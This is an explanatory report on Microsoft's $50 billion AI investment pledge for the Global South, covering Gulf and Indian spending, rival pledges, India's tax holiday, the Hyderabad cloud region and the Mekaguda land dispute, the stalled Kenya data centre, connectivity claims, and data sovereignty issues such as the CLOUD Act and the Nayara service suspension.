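Microsoft could reply that companies in South Asia and East Africa can rent computing power in Abu Dhabi, and that the Gulf has money, land and cheap energy that many of its poorer neighbours lack. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi has helped researchers train models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Microsoft also set up a foundation with G42 and an Abu Dhabi university to promote responsible AI across the Global South.

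This is a reasonable argument for counting part of the money. To count all of it, Microsoft would need to show that most of the computing goes to users in poorer countries, and it has published no figures on this. In its UAE post, it wrote mainly about customers inside the country. The language work is valuable, but a research lab costs very little compared with $5.5 billion of data centres.

The last table shows how much the choice matters. It covers 2026 to 2029 and includes the Gulf plan and both Indian pledges.

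| | If the Gulf counts | If the Gulf does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | $9 billion to $11 billion | None |
| India | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| All other countries | $20 billion to $22 billion | $31 billion |

If spending in the Gulf didn't count, Microsoft would have to spend around $10 billion more in poorer countries to reach $50 billion. That is over 30 times its additional pledge to South Africa.

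Microsoft could settle the question by publishing its list of Global South countries. It must already have one, because it compares AI use in the North and the South, and the same list ought to apply to the pledge. If Microsoft counts the United Arab Emirates as part of the North when it measures that gap, it should not count data centres there as help for the South.

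## What does Microsoft gain, and what did other companies promise?

Microsoft expects to earn money from most of the $50 billion by renting out the computers it installs. This commercial motive is a good reason to believe the spending will happen. It also helps explain why India and the UAE get so much of the money and African countries so little. In India, Amazon and Google plan to spend almost as much each year as Microsoft does, and two Indian conglomerates have promised far more.

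### How a data centre earns money

A cloud company charges customers for the computing they use, by the hour or by the amount of text an AI model processes. In its UAE data centres, Microsoft offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers as well as its own, so it can earn money whichever model a customer uses.

Most of a data centre's costs are fixed, so a company wants large, dependable customers before it builds. As an invented example, suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, with $600 million spent on processors that last six years and $400 million on buildings that last 20. That comes to $120 million a year, and electricity, staff and repairs might add $80 million. If the company can rent out all the capacity for $320 million a year, it makes a profit of $120 million. If it rents out only half, it loses $40 million.

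Governments and banks are among the most dependable customers, and they often want their data kept in the country. Sometimes the law requires it. India's central bank, for example, has made payment companies store their payment data in India since 2018. OpenAI (2026) cites faster responses and rules like this as reasons to run its models inside India for "mission-critical and government workloads". A company without a local data centre can't compete for much of this business.

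The data centre also helps Microsoft sell other products. A ministry that has moved its records to Microsoft's cloud can easily add the company's Copilot assistant, and would find it expensive to switch to a competitor. Training and school discounts may have a similar effect, since students who learn on Microsoft's software are likely to want it at work.

Microsoft openly says in its UAE post that its investments benefit "the shareholders of our company, the people of the UAE", and relations between the two countries. It adds that shareholders rightly expect growth, but that it also judges itself by the local opportunities it creates. These aims are compatible, though the post gives no profit figures to show how the gains are shared.

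### Why India matters

India has 24 million developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, more than any other country but one. Smith and Crampton say the number has grown by over 26% a year since 2020, which doubles it every three years, and that the growth rate had risen to over 36% by the end of 2025. Microsoft can sell these developers GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and the computing power to run what they build.

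Developers alone would not pay for the data centres. If one in ten spent $100 a year, Microsoft would take in $240 million, about 5% of the $4.4 billion a year in its larger India pledge. It also needs big corporate customers, and India has some very large companies. The Tata Group plans to give ChatGPT to its staff over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at its IT company, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). Anthropic reports that Cognizant, an IT services company with a large Indian workforce, is giving its Claude model to 350,000 employees worldwide. Companies like these build software for clients around the world, so an AI supplier that sells to them may also reach their clients.

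India also has many ordinary users. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there in February 2026. India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude app, and Anthropic's annualised revenue there doubled in the months after it announced its Indian expansion in October 2025.

### What the others promised

The table shows the main promises that other companies made at the summit or around it. All of the sums are for India.

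| Company | Amount | Period | Purpose | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion | Seven years from 2026 | AI and data infrastructure | At the summit |
| Adani | $100 billion | To 2035 | Data centres running on renewable energy | At the summit |
| Google | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, undersea cables, training | October 2025 |
| Amazon | $35 billion, later $48 billion | To 2030 | All its Indian businesses, including over $21 billion for AI and cloud | December 2025, raised in June 2026 |
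| OpenAI and Tata | No sum given | Open | 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, perhaps 1,000 later; ChatGPT for Tata staff | At the summit |
| Anthropic and Infosys | No sum given | Open | AI agents for telecoms, finance, manufacturing and software | February 2026 |

Reliance made the largest promise, at $110 billion. According to AFP's *Reliance announces $110b investment at AI summit*, its head, Mukesh Ambani, called the money "nation-building capital" and said India "cannot afford to rent intelligence". Most Indian customers will still be renting AI, but from an Indian company.

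Adani Group's *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) sets a target of 5 gigawatts of data centres, up from a 2-gigawatt platform, and names Google as a partner in Visakhapatnam and Noida and Microsoft as a partner in Hyderabad and Pune. Adani therefore supplies the American companies and may also compete with them. Adding up the companies' promises could count the same data centre twice, once as Adani's construction cost and again as Google's or Microsoft's spending on it.

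Google's $15 billion plan predated the summit. Voice&Data (2026) reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai announced it there, but also traced it to October 2025, and Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes the sum as "recently announced". Google's new offers that week included fibre-optic routes between the United States, India and the Southern Hemisphere, and two $30 million funds for AI in government and science, both open to applicants worldwide.

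Amazon had also made its $35 billion pledge before the summit, and that total covers its whole Indian business, including warehouses and deliveries. Reuters' *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI* (2026) confirms that it added $13 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure in June 2026. That brought its AI and cloud total to $21 billion, which is the fairest figure to compare with Microsoft's pledge. About $8 billion of this predates the June addition and may be largely an old promise. In 2023, Amazon's *AWS's long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* set out plans to spend $12.7 billion on cloud infrastructure by 2030. If that spending were spread evenly over eight years, $7.9 billion would fall in the last five.

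The three American companies' pledges average similar amounts per year: about $4.4 billion for Microsoft's larger India pledge, $4.2 billion for Amazon's AI and cloud spending, and $3 billion for Google. Reliance's promise averages nearly $16 billion a year, more than the roughly $10 billion a year Microsoft needs to spend to meet its pledge for the entire Global South. But Reliance and Adani have given themselves much longer, and it is easy in 2026 to promise spending as far off as 2035.

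India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years, as Nolan reports. At a steady rate, these five companies would spend only about $75 billion in that time, even with Amazon's later increase. The minister must have been counting on many other investors, much faster spending, or money that will arrive after the two years.

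OpenAI and Anthropic made commercial deals instead of investment pledges. Under OpenAI's deal, Tata Consultancy Services supplies the data centre, OpenAI becomes the centre's first customer, and Tata buys access to ChatGPT. Anthropic and Infosys will develop AI tools for companies in regulated industries. Microsoft could profit from that partnership too, since it runs one of the three big cloud platforms that sell Claude.

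### India's tax holiday

Foreign cloud companies had long worried that a server in India could expose their profits to Indian tax. Under tax treaties, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, roughly a fixed place of business. Indian authorities have interpreted the term broadly. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) cites a 2007 ruling that booking terminals in travel agents' offices gave the company Galileo a permanent establishment. A 2018 ruling went against Mastercard over processing devices that its Indian subsidiary owned. On similar reasoning, India might have claimed part of Microsoft's profit from serving a German bank from servers in Hyderabad.

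India's 2026 budget offered foreign companies a tax exemption until 31 March 2047 on income from using Indian data centres. The Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) presents the exemption as a way to give investors certainty over the long life of a data centre. The main conditions are that an Indian company operates the building, the foreign company neither owns nor operates any part of it, and sales to users in India go through an Indian reseller.

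The ownership rule is less strict than it sounds because the operator can be the foreign company's own subsidiary. If the subsidiary charges its parent 15% more than its costs, India's tax authorities will accept the price without detailed checks. For example, if a subsidiary spends $100 million running a data centre, its American parent could pay it $115 million and sell the computing abroad for $200 million. India would tax the subsidiary's $15 million profit but would not tax the parent's $85 million.

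Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers sales within India. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026) says it doesn't cover services to Indian customers. Vasudevan and colleagues think a foreign cloud company could argue that it also covers income from its Indian resellers. India would then tax the reseller's profit but not the foreign company's.

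The clearest beneficiaries are companies that serve foreign customers from India. A data centre in Pune that mainly served European banks could reduce Microsoft's tax bill and could still count towards the pledge if Microsoft counts spending by location.

Opposition politicians questioned the tax holiday in March, and finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman replied that it came with "structural conditionalities" (MyInd, *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage*, 2026). Five months later, Parliament loosened some of these conditions. The new law no longer requires the government to approve each foreign company and data centre, and it lets Indian operators lease their buildings (PRS Legislative Research, *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*). The bill received presidential assent on 17 August (Rao, *India's Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*). The industry body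 Nasscom had argued against using the exemption to impose wider investment or sourcing conditions (IANS, *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem*, 2026).

Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all announced their large India plans by December 2025, before the budget, so the tax holiday probably wasn't their original reason for investing. It may have influenced Amazon's increase in June, and it gives all three a reason to place more of their worldwide computing in India.

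### American exports and Chinese downloads

The US government wants other countries to build on American AI. An executive order of July 2025 made this official policy, with a programme to promote complete export packages, from chips to applications. In New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised global oversight of AI and urged countries to adopt American technology and build their own capabilities on it. "Complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country," he said. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains.

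Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology". A ministry that rents technology from Microsoft uses it without owning it.

Microsoft benefits from this policy and also depends on it, because it needs American export licences to ship advanced chips to some countries. Under the Biden administration, it obtained licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. A policy change in Washington could slow Microsoft's plans even where it has money and customers.

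Chinese companies compete partly by giving models away. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, adapt and run without paying the developer for each use. A university in Nairobi could run a small model on its own machines, and a start-up could build a product on one without depending on an American company's prices. Users still have to pay for chips and electricity, and the largest models need far more computing than most schools or small businesses can afford.

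Free models threaten Microsoft less than they threaten a company that earns its money only from models. If a customer in Kenya downloads a Chinese model and rents computers from Microsoft to run it, Microsoft loses a Copilot sale but still earns the rent. It loses both if the customer uses a Chinese cloud. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese companies to expand their data centres abroad, according to research cited by the Press Information Bureau, and that would challenge Microsoft more directly. The rivalry helps governments in the Global South, since a buyer with a credible Chinese alternative can ask Microsoft for a better deal.

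### Where profit sends the money

The commercial motive makes the spending more likely to last. The operator of a data centre with paying customers can buy new processors from its income, while a donated centre would need further donations to replace them. Amazon increased its pledge by $13 billion six months after its previous one, and an aid budget is unlikely to grow that quickly.

But companies seeking profit also direct money towards customers who can pay. Microsoft has promised far more to the UAE than to South Africa. The other companies' promises are all for India, though that is partly because the summit was held there. Smith and Crampton reasonably write that it is "difficult to imagine" meeting the Global South's needs without foreign investment, but foreign investors choose countries by expected returns as well as need.

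The same thing happens within countries. One of Anthropic's Indian partners, the education charity Pratham, was testing an exam-practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools in early 2026, while Cognizant's order covers more than 300,000 people.

Large markets contain many poor people, and India has far more poor people than most African countries have inhabitants. A data centre in Hyderabad could help them through cheaper public services or better advice for farmers, if somebody builds those services and pays to run them. Microsoft has much less commercial reason to invest in countries with few paying customers, so those countries will depend more on its grants, training and research, which cost less than the data centres and would be easier to cut if profits fell.

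## What has been built so far?

The clearest result since the announcement is a large cloud region in Hyderabad, India, which Microsoft opened on 6 August 2026. In Kenya, Microsoft and its Emirati partner G42 have not started building the data centre they announced in 2024. Microsoft met its internet-access goal, although it counted everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they go online. Most of this work began before Microsoft announced the $50 billion, so it shows more about how the company builds in poorer countries than about what the pledge has added.

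| Place | Project | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad, India | Cloud region with three availability zones | Open since August 2026 |
| Gulf states | More data centres, backup cables | Expansion continuing despite the Iran war; cables planned by 2030 |
| Olkaria, Kenya | Geothermal data centre with G42 | Not started; talks stalled |
| South Africa | Expansion of existing cloud regions | Planned, including land, power and water supply |
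| Chile and Malaysia | First cloud region in each country | Both open since 2025 |
| Several continents | Internet coverage for 250 million people | Microsoft declared the goal met in February 2026 |

### Hyderabad

The Hyderabad region has three "availability zones". These are separate data centres, each with its own power, network and cooling, as Telangana Today's *Microsoft unveils Azure Cloud availability zones in central India* (2021) explains. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, customers who also keep their data in another can carry on working.

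Microsoft (2026) named four early customers: the Adani conglomerate, HDFC Bank, the lender Bajaj and the payments company PB Pay. HDFC Bank already uses Microsoft's Pune region and wants Hyderabad as a backup in case the entire Pune region fails. Not every Microsoft service was available in Hyderabad on the first day, and the company is adding more. Microsoft formally launched the Hyderabad region on 21 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Launches Cloud Region in Hyderabad* (2026).

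The Hyderabad cloud region is Microsoft's largest in India. The Next Web's *Microsoft brings its fourth Indian cloud region online in Hyderabad* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the company compared the region's area to that of two cricket stadiums the size of Eden Gardens in Kolkata. Floor area is a poor measure of computing power, since a room of AI processors can use many times as much electricity as a room of ordinary servers. Power capacity in megawatts would be more useful, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't give it.

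Microsoft planned this region years before it pledged $17.5 billion to India in December 2025, though The Next Web calls the region the first delivery against that pledge. Land Conflict Watch's *Data centre and dispossession*, an entry in a database of Indian land disputes, dates Microsoft's purchase of one of the sites to March 2022, when the company planned to spend 150 billion rupees (about $2 billion at the time) on the region over 15 years. Its consultants expected the data centre on that site to be ready by 2025. Some of the newer money may have paid for equipment installed in 2026, but Microsoft would almost certainly have opened the region without the later pledges.

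### Cooling without water

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centres remove this heat by evaporating water, because it is cheap. An AI data centre can use up to two million litres of water a day, as much as 6,500 households, according to APC's *Seeding change*, an article by three researchers at the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian nonprofit.

Microsoft's newer design works more like a car radiator. Builders fill a closed loop of pipes with water once, and the same water circulates between the servers and chillers, which release the heat into the outside air. Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s ‘Zero-Water’ Promise* (2026) points out that the zero-water claim covers only cooling, and that kitchens and toilets still need water. The magazine also treats the claim as describing the design, not measured performance, because Microsoft has not published measurements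 from Hyderabad through an Indian summer. Microsoft's announcement on the day the region opened uses the future tense, saying the region "will feature" air-cooled chillers.

The design should still save a great deal of water if it works as planned. But chillers need far more electricity than evaporative cooling, and they need most of it on the hottest days, when air conditioner use is also high. Many power stations also use water for cooling, so some of the water use moves from Hyderabad to wherever the electricity is generated.

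Microsoft has signed long-term electricity contracts supporting more than 1,000 megawatts of new solar, wind and hybrid projects in India, of which over 630 megawatts are running. These projects feed the national grid, and the contracts cover all of Microsoft's Indian operations, so they do not show how much power the Hyderabad region uses or where it comes from at night. Solar and wind farms usually produce well below their maximum. If the running projects average a quarter of their capacity, they supply about 160 megawatts.

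### The dispute in Mekaguda

One of the Hyderabad sites is in Mekaguda, a village south of the city, where Microsoft has been in a dispute with residents since 2022. A state agency, the Telangana State Industrial Infrastructure Corporation, assembled about 22 acres there and transferred them to the company. Residents complained to officials that Microsoft had taken land outside its boundary and blocked a track they used for farming and grazing. The officials upheld the transfer on the grounds that the project served a public purpose.

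In July 2023, 57 residents took Microsoft and 35 other companies and public bodies to the Telangana High Court. They alleged that Microsoft had fenced off about 380 metres of the track and was using nearby Tungakunta lake as a dump. They also alleged that industrial activity had polluted the groundwater of five villages, home to 20,000 people. The case was still pending in September 2025, the date of Land Conflict Watch's latest information.

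Reporters from Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, visited Mekaguda in 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft’s Telangana data center allegedly illegally dumping waste in local lake* says they saw pipes sticking out of Microsoft's wall and a flattened, fenced area beside it, but could not confirm that Microsoft had laid the pipes or put up the fence. Microsoft denies encroaching on any lake or disposing of waste improperly, and told Rest of World in 2026 that the site "is not a manufacturing operation". Waste from a building site could still reach a lake, and the residents went to court three years before the region opened.

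The Digital Empowerment Foundation then spent eight months interviewing people in Mekaguda and Begarikancha, another village near Hyderabad with a data centre. Rest of World reports that the study covered both Microsoft and Amazon. In one village people were buying their drinking water, and in another they said polluted water had harmed cattle and crops. The researchers' article does not identify which village had which problem, and it relies on interviews and discussion groups rather than water tests. It is good evidence of residents' worries, but it does not show that Microsoft caused the harm.

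The complaints about land are easier to assess. Many farmers held "assigned" land, which the government had given to families from historically disadvantaged groups and which they could not freely sell. People in that position have little bargaining power, and residents told the researchers that compensation was often below the land's real value. BehanBox's *Distributing land like candy* (2026), an investigation into India's data centre boom, also describes Mekaguda farmers as "coaxed or coerced" into giving up land. Since a state agency assembled the site, the state probably had more say than Microsoft over what farmers received. Microsoft could still have asked how the agency obtained the land before accepting it.

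Residents also hoped for jobs. Microsoft's consultants expected the Mekaguda data centre to employ 180 people, and the Digital Empowerment Foundation found that local people had mostly got low-paid work in security and maintenance.

The new cooling system reduces the water that Microsoft takes for cooling, but it does not resolve the lawsuit, which is about land, dumping and pollution.

### The Gulf after the Iran war

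At the start of 2026, Microsoft had working data centres in the UAE and American export licences for the equivalent of a total of 81,900 Nvidia A100 chips. To reassure Washington about where such technology might end up, Microsoft and G42 work under an agreement on cybersecurity, data protection and export controls that they drew up in consultation with the American and UAE governments, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans to invest USD15 billion*.

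The war with Iran began on 28 February, 11 days after Microsoft published its pledge. Attacks hit Amazon's data centres in the region, but the September interview with Smith in Geo News mentions no damage to Microsoft's sites. By then the UAE had been largely free of attacks since May, but several neighbours still faced threats.

The war exposed a weakness in availability zones, the usual way of protecting data. They work well against fires and power cuts, which normally affect one building at a time, but an enemy can attack several buildings in the same city on the same night. The surest protection is a second copy in another country, but customers can only reach it if the cables out of their own country still work.

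Microsoft plans undersea and overland cables for the region, and Warner describes them as backup connectivity. A country with several routes can reroute its traffic when one cable fails, and an overland route also avoids the narrow straits where ships or fighting could cut several undersea cables at once. The cables may take years to build, so Gulf customers will have to rely mainly on existing routes for now.

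In the first week of the war, Microsoft also sent local partners advice on protecting their systems, and its pitch to Gulf governments now includes "digital resilience". Smith says Microsoft is adding to its pre-war plans. He has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but Microsoft would be unlikely to promise more buildings if it expected to lose them.

### The data centre that Kenya did not get

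In May 2024, during Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi. It would run on Kenya's abundant geothermal power, which is electricity made with steam from hot rock underground. The first phase would cost $1 billion and open in about two years. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that the companies had not broken ground by May 2026, the original target date.

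Ruto gave one of the two explanations for the delay, which is a shortage of electricity. He told a meeting in Nairobi that the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of around 3,000 megawatts, and that running it would mean cutting off power to half the country.

The other explanation is a disagreement over payment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and that the talks broke down when the government could not promise as much as they wanted.

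Both are probably true, but the payment guarantee looks like the more immediate obstacle. A third of 3,000 megawatts is 1,000 megawatts, and $1 billion does not buy a data centre of that size. Adani plans to spend $100 billion on 5,000 megawatts in India, and at that rate $1 billion might pay for about 50 megawatts. The comparison is rough because the two budgets may cover different things, but it suggests that Ruto was describing a much larger complex that might follow the first phase.

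Kenya can supply a data centre of around 50 megawatts. The telecoms company Airtel Africa has been building a 44-megawatt one at Tatu City, near Nairobi. At Olkaria, the state power company KenGen has just rebuilt the country's oldest geothermal plant, raising its output from 45 to 63 megawatts, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya's Oldest Geothermal Plant Is Rebuilt* (2026). But Kenya would need about 16 plants of that size to supply the full 1,000 megawatts.

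Ruto also had reason to emphasise electricity, because he faces an election in 2027 and was using the data centre to argue for his plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other large projects, partly by selling state assets. Semafor's reporting also supports the financial explanation. Kenya's technology ministry had asked the Treasury to approve funding for the project, but the Treasury did not approve it.

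Microsoft wants a guarantee because it wants dependable customers before it builds, and Kenya has few as large as an Indian bank. But a guarantee moves the risk of unused capacity from Microsoft to Kenyan taxpayers. If the government promised to buy 50% of the capacity and its ministries used only 10%, it would have to pay for the unused 40% every year. Kenya is also short of money for power lines and schools.

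The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* stresses that nobody has cancelled the project. PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country* quotes John Tanui, the senior official at Kenya's information ministry, as saying it had "not failed or withdrawn", but he said its scale needed more work. In September, Microsoft appointed a new East Africa head with a background in government relations. Whitehead (2026) still called the data centre the company's "most stalled African project" in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*.

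### South Africa, Chile and Malaysia

Microsoft is taking a more cautious approach in South Africa, where it already has data centres and paying customers. Semafor reports that Microsoft announced plans in April 2026 to spend $329 million there, which is probably the same money as its earlier pledge of 5.4 billion rand. Smith said it would go towards land for future data centres, "power and water readiness" and more capacity in the existing regions. Some of the money will prepare sites for computers that Microsoft may install years later.

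Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. It has only 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, even counting South Africa's, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

In Latin America and Southeast Asia, Microsoft has finished several projects, including its first cloud regions in Chile and Malaysia. Both opened in 2025 after several years of preparation. They add to the cloud services local companies can rent, but as in Hyderabad, Microsoft began the work well before the pledge and spent much of the money before it too.

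### Who counts as "reached"?

In 2022 Microsoft set a goal of extending internet access to 250 million people by the end of 2025, including 100 million in Africa. In November 2025 it announced that it had reached more than 117 million people in Africa (Microsoft, 2025). On 24 February 2026, a week after the pledge, Microsoft announced in *Celebrating 250 million* (2026) that it had met the whole goal, having extended access to 299 million people worldwide, including 124 million in Africa.

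These people live where a network is available, but many may not use it. Microsoft writes of "connectivity coverage", and ITU (2025), the United Nations telecoms agency, similarly describes the goal as reaching people with high-speed internet coverage. Someone who lives near a new mast but cannot afford a phone would therefore count. So might someone who already had a slow connection, because the goal includes "underserved" communities as well as those with no service.

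The difference can be large, judging by Microsoft's figures for Zambia. Microsoft estimates that 12% of people there use generative AI, compared with 34% of those with internet access. If nobody uses AI without internet access, only about 35% of Zambians have it. If the 124 million Africans in Microsoft's total went online at that rate, about 44 million would be using the internet. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because Microsoft has not published the number of actual users.

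Local companies do most of the building. Internet traffic usually reaches an African country through an undersea cable and crosses it on fibre-optic lines between the main towns. The expensive part is the "last mile" from there to people's homes, because a village of a few hundred poor households may never pay back the cost of a trench and a cable. Microsoft's partners tackle different parts of the route:

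- Cassava Technologies expands regional networks and internet access in South Africa, Malawi, Kenya and Zambia.
- Tizeti, in Nigeria and Ghana, runs Wi-Fi networks on solar power, so it can work where the electricity supply is unreliable.
- Mawingu, a Kenyan internet provider, is connecting 450 community hubs, such as farmers' cooperatives, with help from Microsoft and the satellite company Starlink. A dish at the hub exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit, so nobody has to lay a cable to the village.

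A shared hub is cheap per person, but people have to travel to it. Even if each of the 450 hubs served 1,000 people, they would reach 450,000, or less than 0.4% of Microsoft's African total of 124 million. Most of those 124 million must therefore live within range of much larger networks. Microsoft does not break its total down by partner or explain how much of this coverage the partners would have built without its help.

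In Developing Telecoms' *Microsoft on connecting 117 million Africans and what comes next*, Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, calls connectivity "only the first step" and describes a rice cooperative whose farmers used to keep records on paper and now upload them as they work. The next phase is meant to focus on use, with more training, energy supply and finance. But Microsoft announced it without a new numerical target or date, so its progress will be harder to check than progress toward the old goal.

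### What limits the building

Electricity limits data centres much more in a small country than in a large one. Microsoft's renewable contracts in India support about as much capacity as Ruto said the Kenyan complex would need, and India's grid is large enough to absorb them. The state of Telangana alone wants 5,000 megawatts of data centres by 2029, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Unveils Fourth Cloud Region In India, Bolstering Telangana's Tech Ambitions* (2026). That is well above Kenya's installed generating capacity.

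A data centre also needs a strong connection to the grid, and governments often help to provide it. In Mekaguda, Telangana's IT minister promised Microsoft an upgraded substation and told local officials to resolve the company's problems with the village council by the end of the day, according to The Siasat Daily's *IT min asks Microsoft to finish expansion of data centres by 2025*. Telangana also classes data centres as essential services, which guarantees them uninterrupted power. The guarantee makes the state attractive to Microsoft, but in a shortage, households and farms could face power cuts instead.

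Microsoft can work around some of the other limits by spending more. It can save water by using more electricity, and prepare for war by paying for extra cables and copies of data. It is willing to do so where customers will cover the cost, as they probably will in the Gulf.

The Kenyan guarantee is harder to replace, because the problem is a lack of dependable customers. A development bank could take on part of the risk, as they sometimes do for private power stations. The companies could also start smaller, which Bloomberg's sources think they may do. A 20-megawatt data centre would need a much smaller guarantee from the Treasury, and Kenya could run it on a third of the rebuilt Olkaria plant's output.

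## Who controls the data centres and the data in them?

Microsoft's data centres in Hyderabad are in India, but Microsoft also has to obey American law. A US court could order it to hand over data stored in India, and sanctions could force it to stop serving an Indian customer. Microsoft sells systems that reduce both risks, and the most independent of them give it little day-to-day power over the customer. It can still cut off customers in its public cloud, which is probably where most of the $50 billion is going. In July 2025, an Indian oil company lost its email because of sanctions that neither India nor the United States had imposed.

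### Four kinds of control

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to decide who runs the computing systems it depends on, who can read the data in them, and who can switch them off. It requires at least four kinds of control, and a country can have one without the others.

Governments most often regulate where data is stored. If a bank keeps its records in the country, local courts and police can get access to the machines. But an engineer in Seattle with the right access can read a file in Hyderabad, so storing data locally gives a country less control than it seems to. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise argues that India cannot achieve digital sovereignty through local infrastructure alone.

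Control of the data also depends on who holds the encryption keys. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. If the customer keeps the key on its own hardware, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because a question has to be unscrambled before a model can process it. "Confidential computing" reduces this problem by unscrambling data only inside a protected part of the processor.

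Control also depends on which laws bind the operator. Microsoft has to follow American law as an American company, its Indian subsidiary has to follow Indian law, and its European staff have to follow European law. Moving data to India makes Indian law apply, but the other laws still apply too. The new tax exemption requires an Indian operator, but that operator can have an American parent company.

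Lastly, the company that sells cloud software can usually shut it off remotely, because the software regularly checks accounts and licences with that company.

Public debate often confuses the power to cut off a customer's service with the power to read its data. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, criticises the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, for doing this. The two powers also need different remedies, because a customer with its own encryption keys can keep its files secret and still lose its email.

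### When American courts ask for data

Under the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), the best-known American law on data held abroad, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored. The law grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed. Congress passed the act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

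Under the act, officials generally need a judge to approve a warrant in a criminal case before they can read someone's emails, so they cannot browse foreign data at will. A foreign ministry probably has more to fear from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American agencies collect intelligence with the help of American companies.

Microsoft responds that it contests demands when it has a legal basis for doing so. It has "quite a history of doing that", according to a statement in CX Today's *Microsoft Steps Up Efforts to Support European Customers' Data Sovereignty*, and the Dublin case supports this. But *Europe's Cloud Providers Push Back Against 'Sovereignty-Washing'* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also admitted it cannot guarantee European customers' data sovereignty under the CLOUD Act.

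Microsoft is less able to contest American demands for data when the customer is Indian or Kenyan. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American judge to cancel or change a demand that conflicts with foreign law. The judge weighs American interests, the foreign government's interests and the penalties the provider would face abroad. This procedure is available only if the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, according to *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, by the law firm CMS. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts only two such agreements, with Britain and Australia. For data in India, Microsoft would have to rely on older and vaguer court doctrine about respect for foreign law.

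An agreement would also benefit India, whose police could ask American companies for evidence directly. But as CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* describes, Washington must first assess whether the other country's law adequately protects privacy and civil liberties. Many governments might fail that assessment or resent it. For now, customers worried about American warrants are better protected by holding their own encryption keys than by relying on Microsoft's lawyers.

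### How Nayara lost its email

Nayara Energy runs India's third-biggest refinery, at Vadinar in Gujarat, and about 6,600 filling stations. It has roughly 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it.

Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including Outlook email and Teams messaging. Reuters' sources put the suspension at 22 July, but the Indian news agency PTI gave 28 July. Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff.com for replacement email, as reported in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It also went to the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data although it had paid for its licences in full.

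On 28 July the court formally called on Microsoft to respond, and by the hearing on 30 July Microsoft had restored the services. According to Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if it had further trouble. He did not rule on whether Microsoft may cut off an Indian customer to obey European law. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that the case ended in Nayara's favour, which is true only of the practical result.

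Microsoft confirmed that it had restored Nayara Energy's services and said it was in "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity", according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The company did not publicly explain what had changed between the suspension and the restoration.

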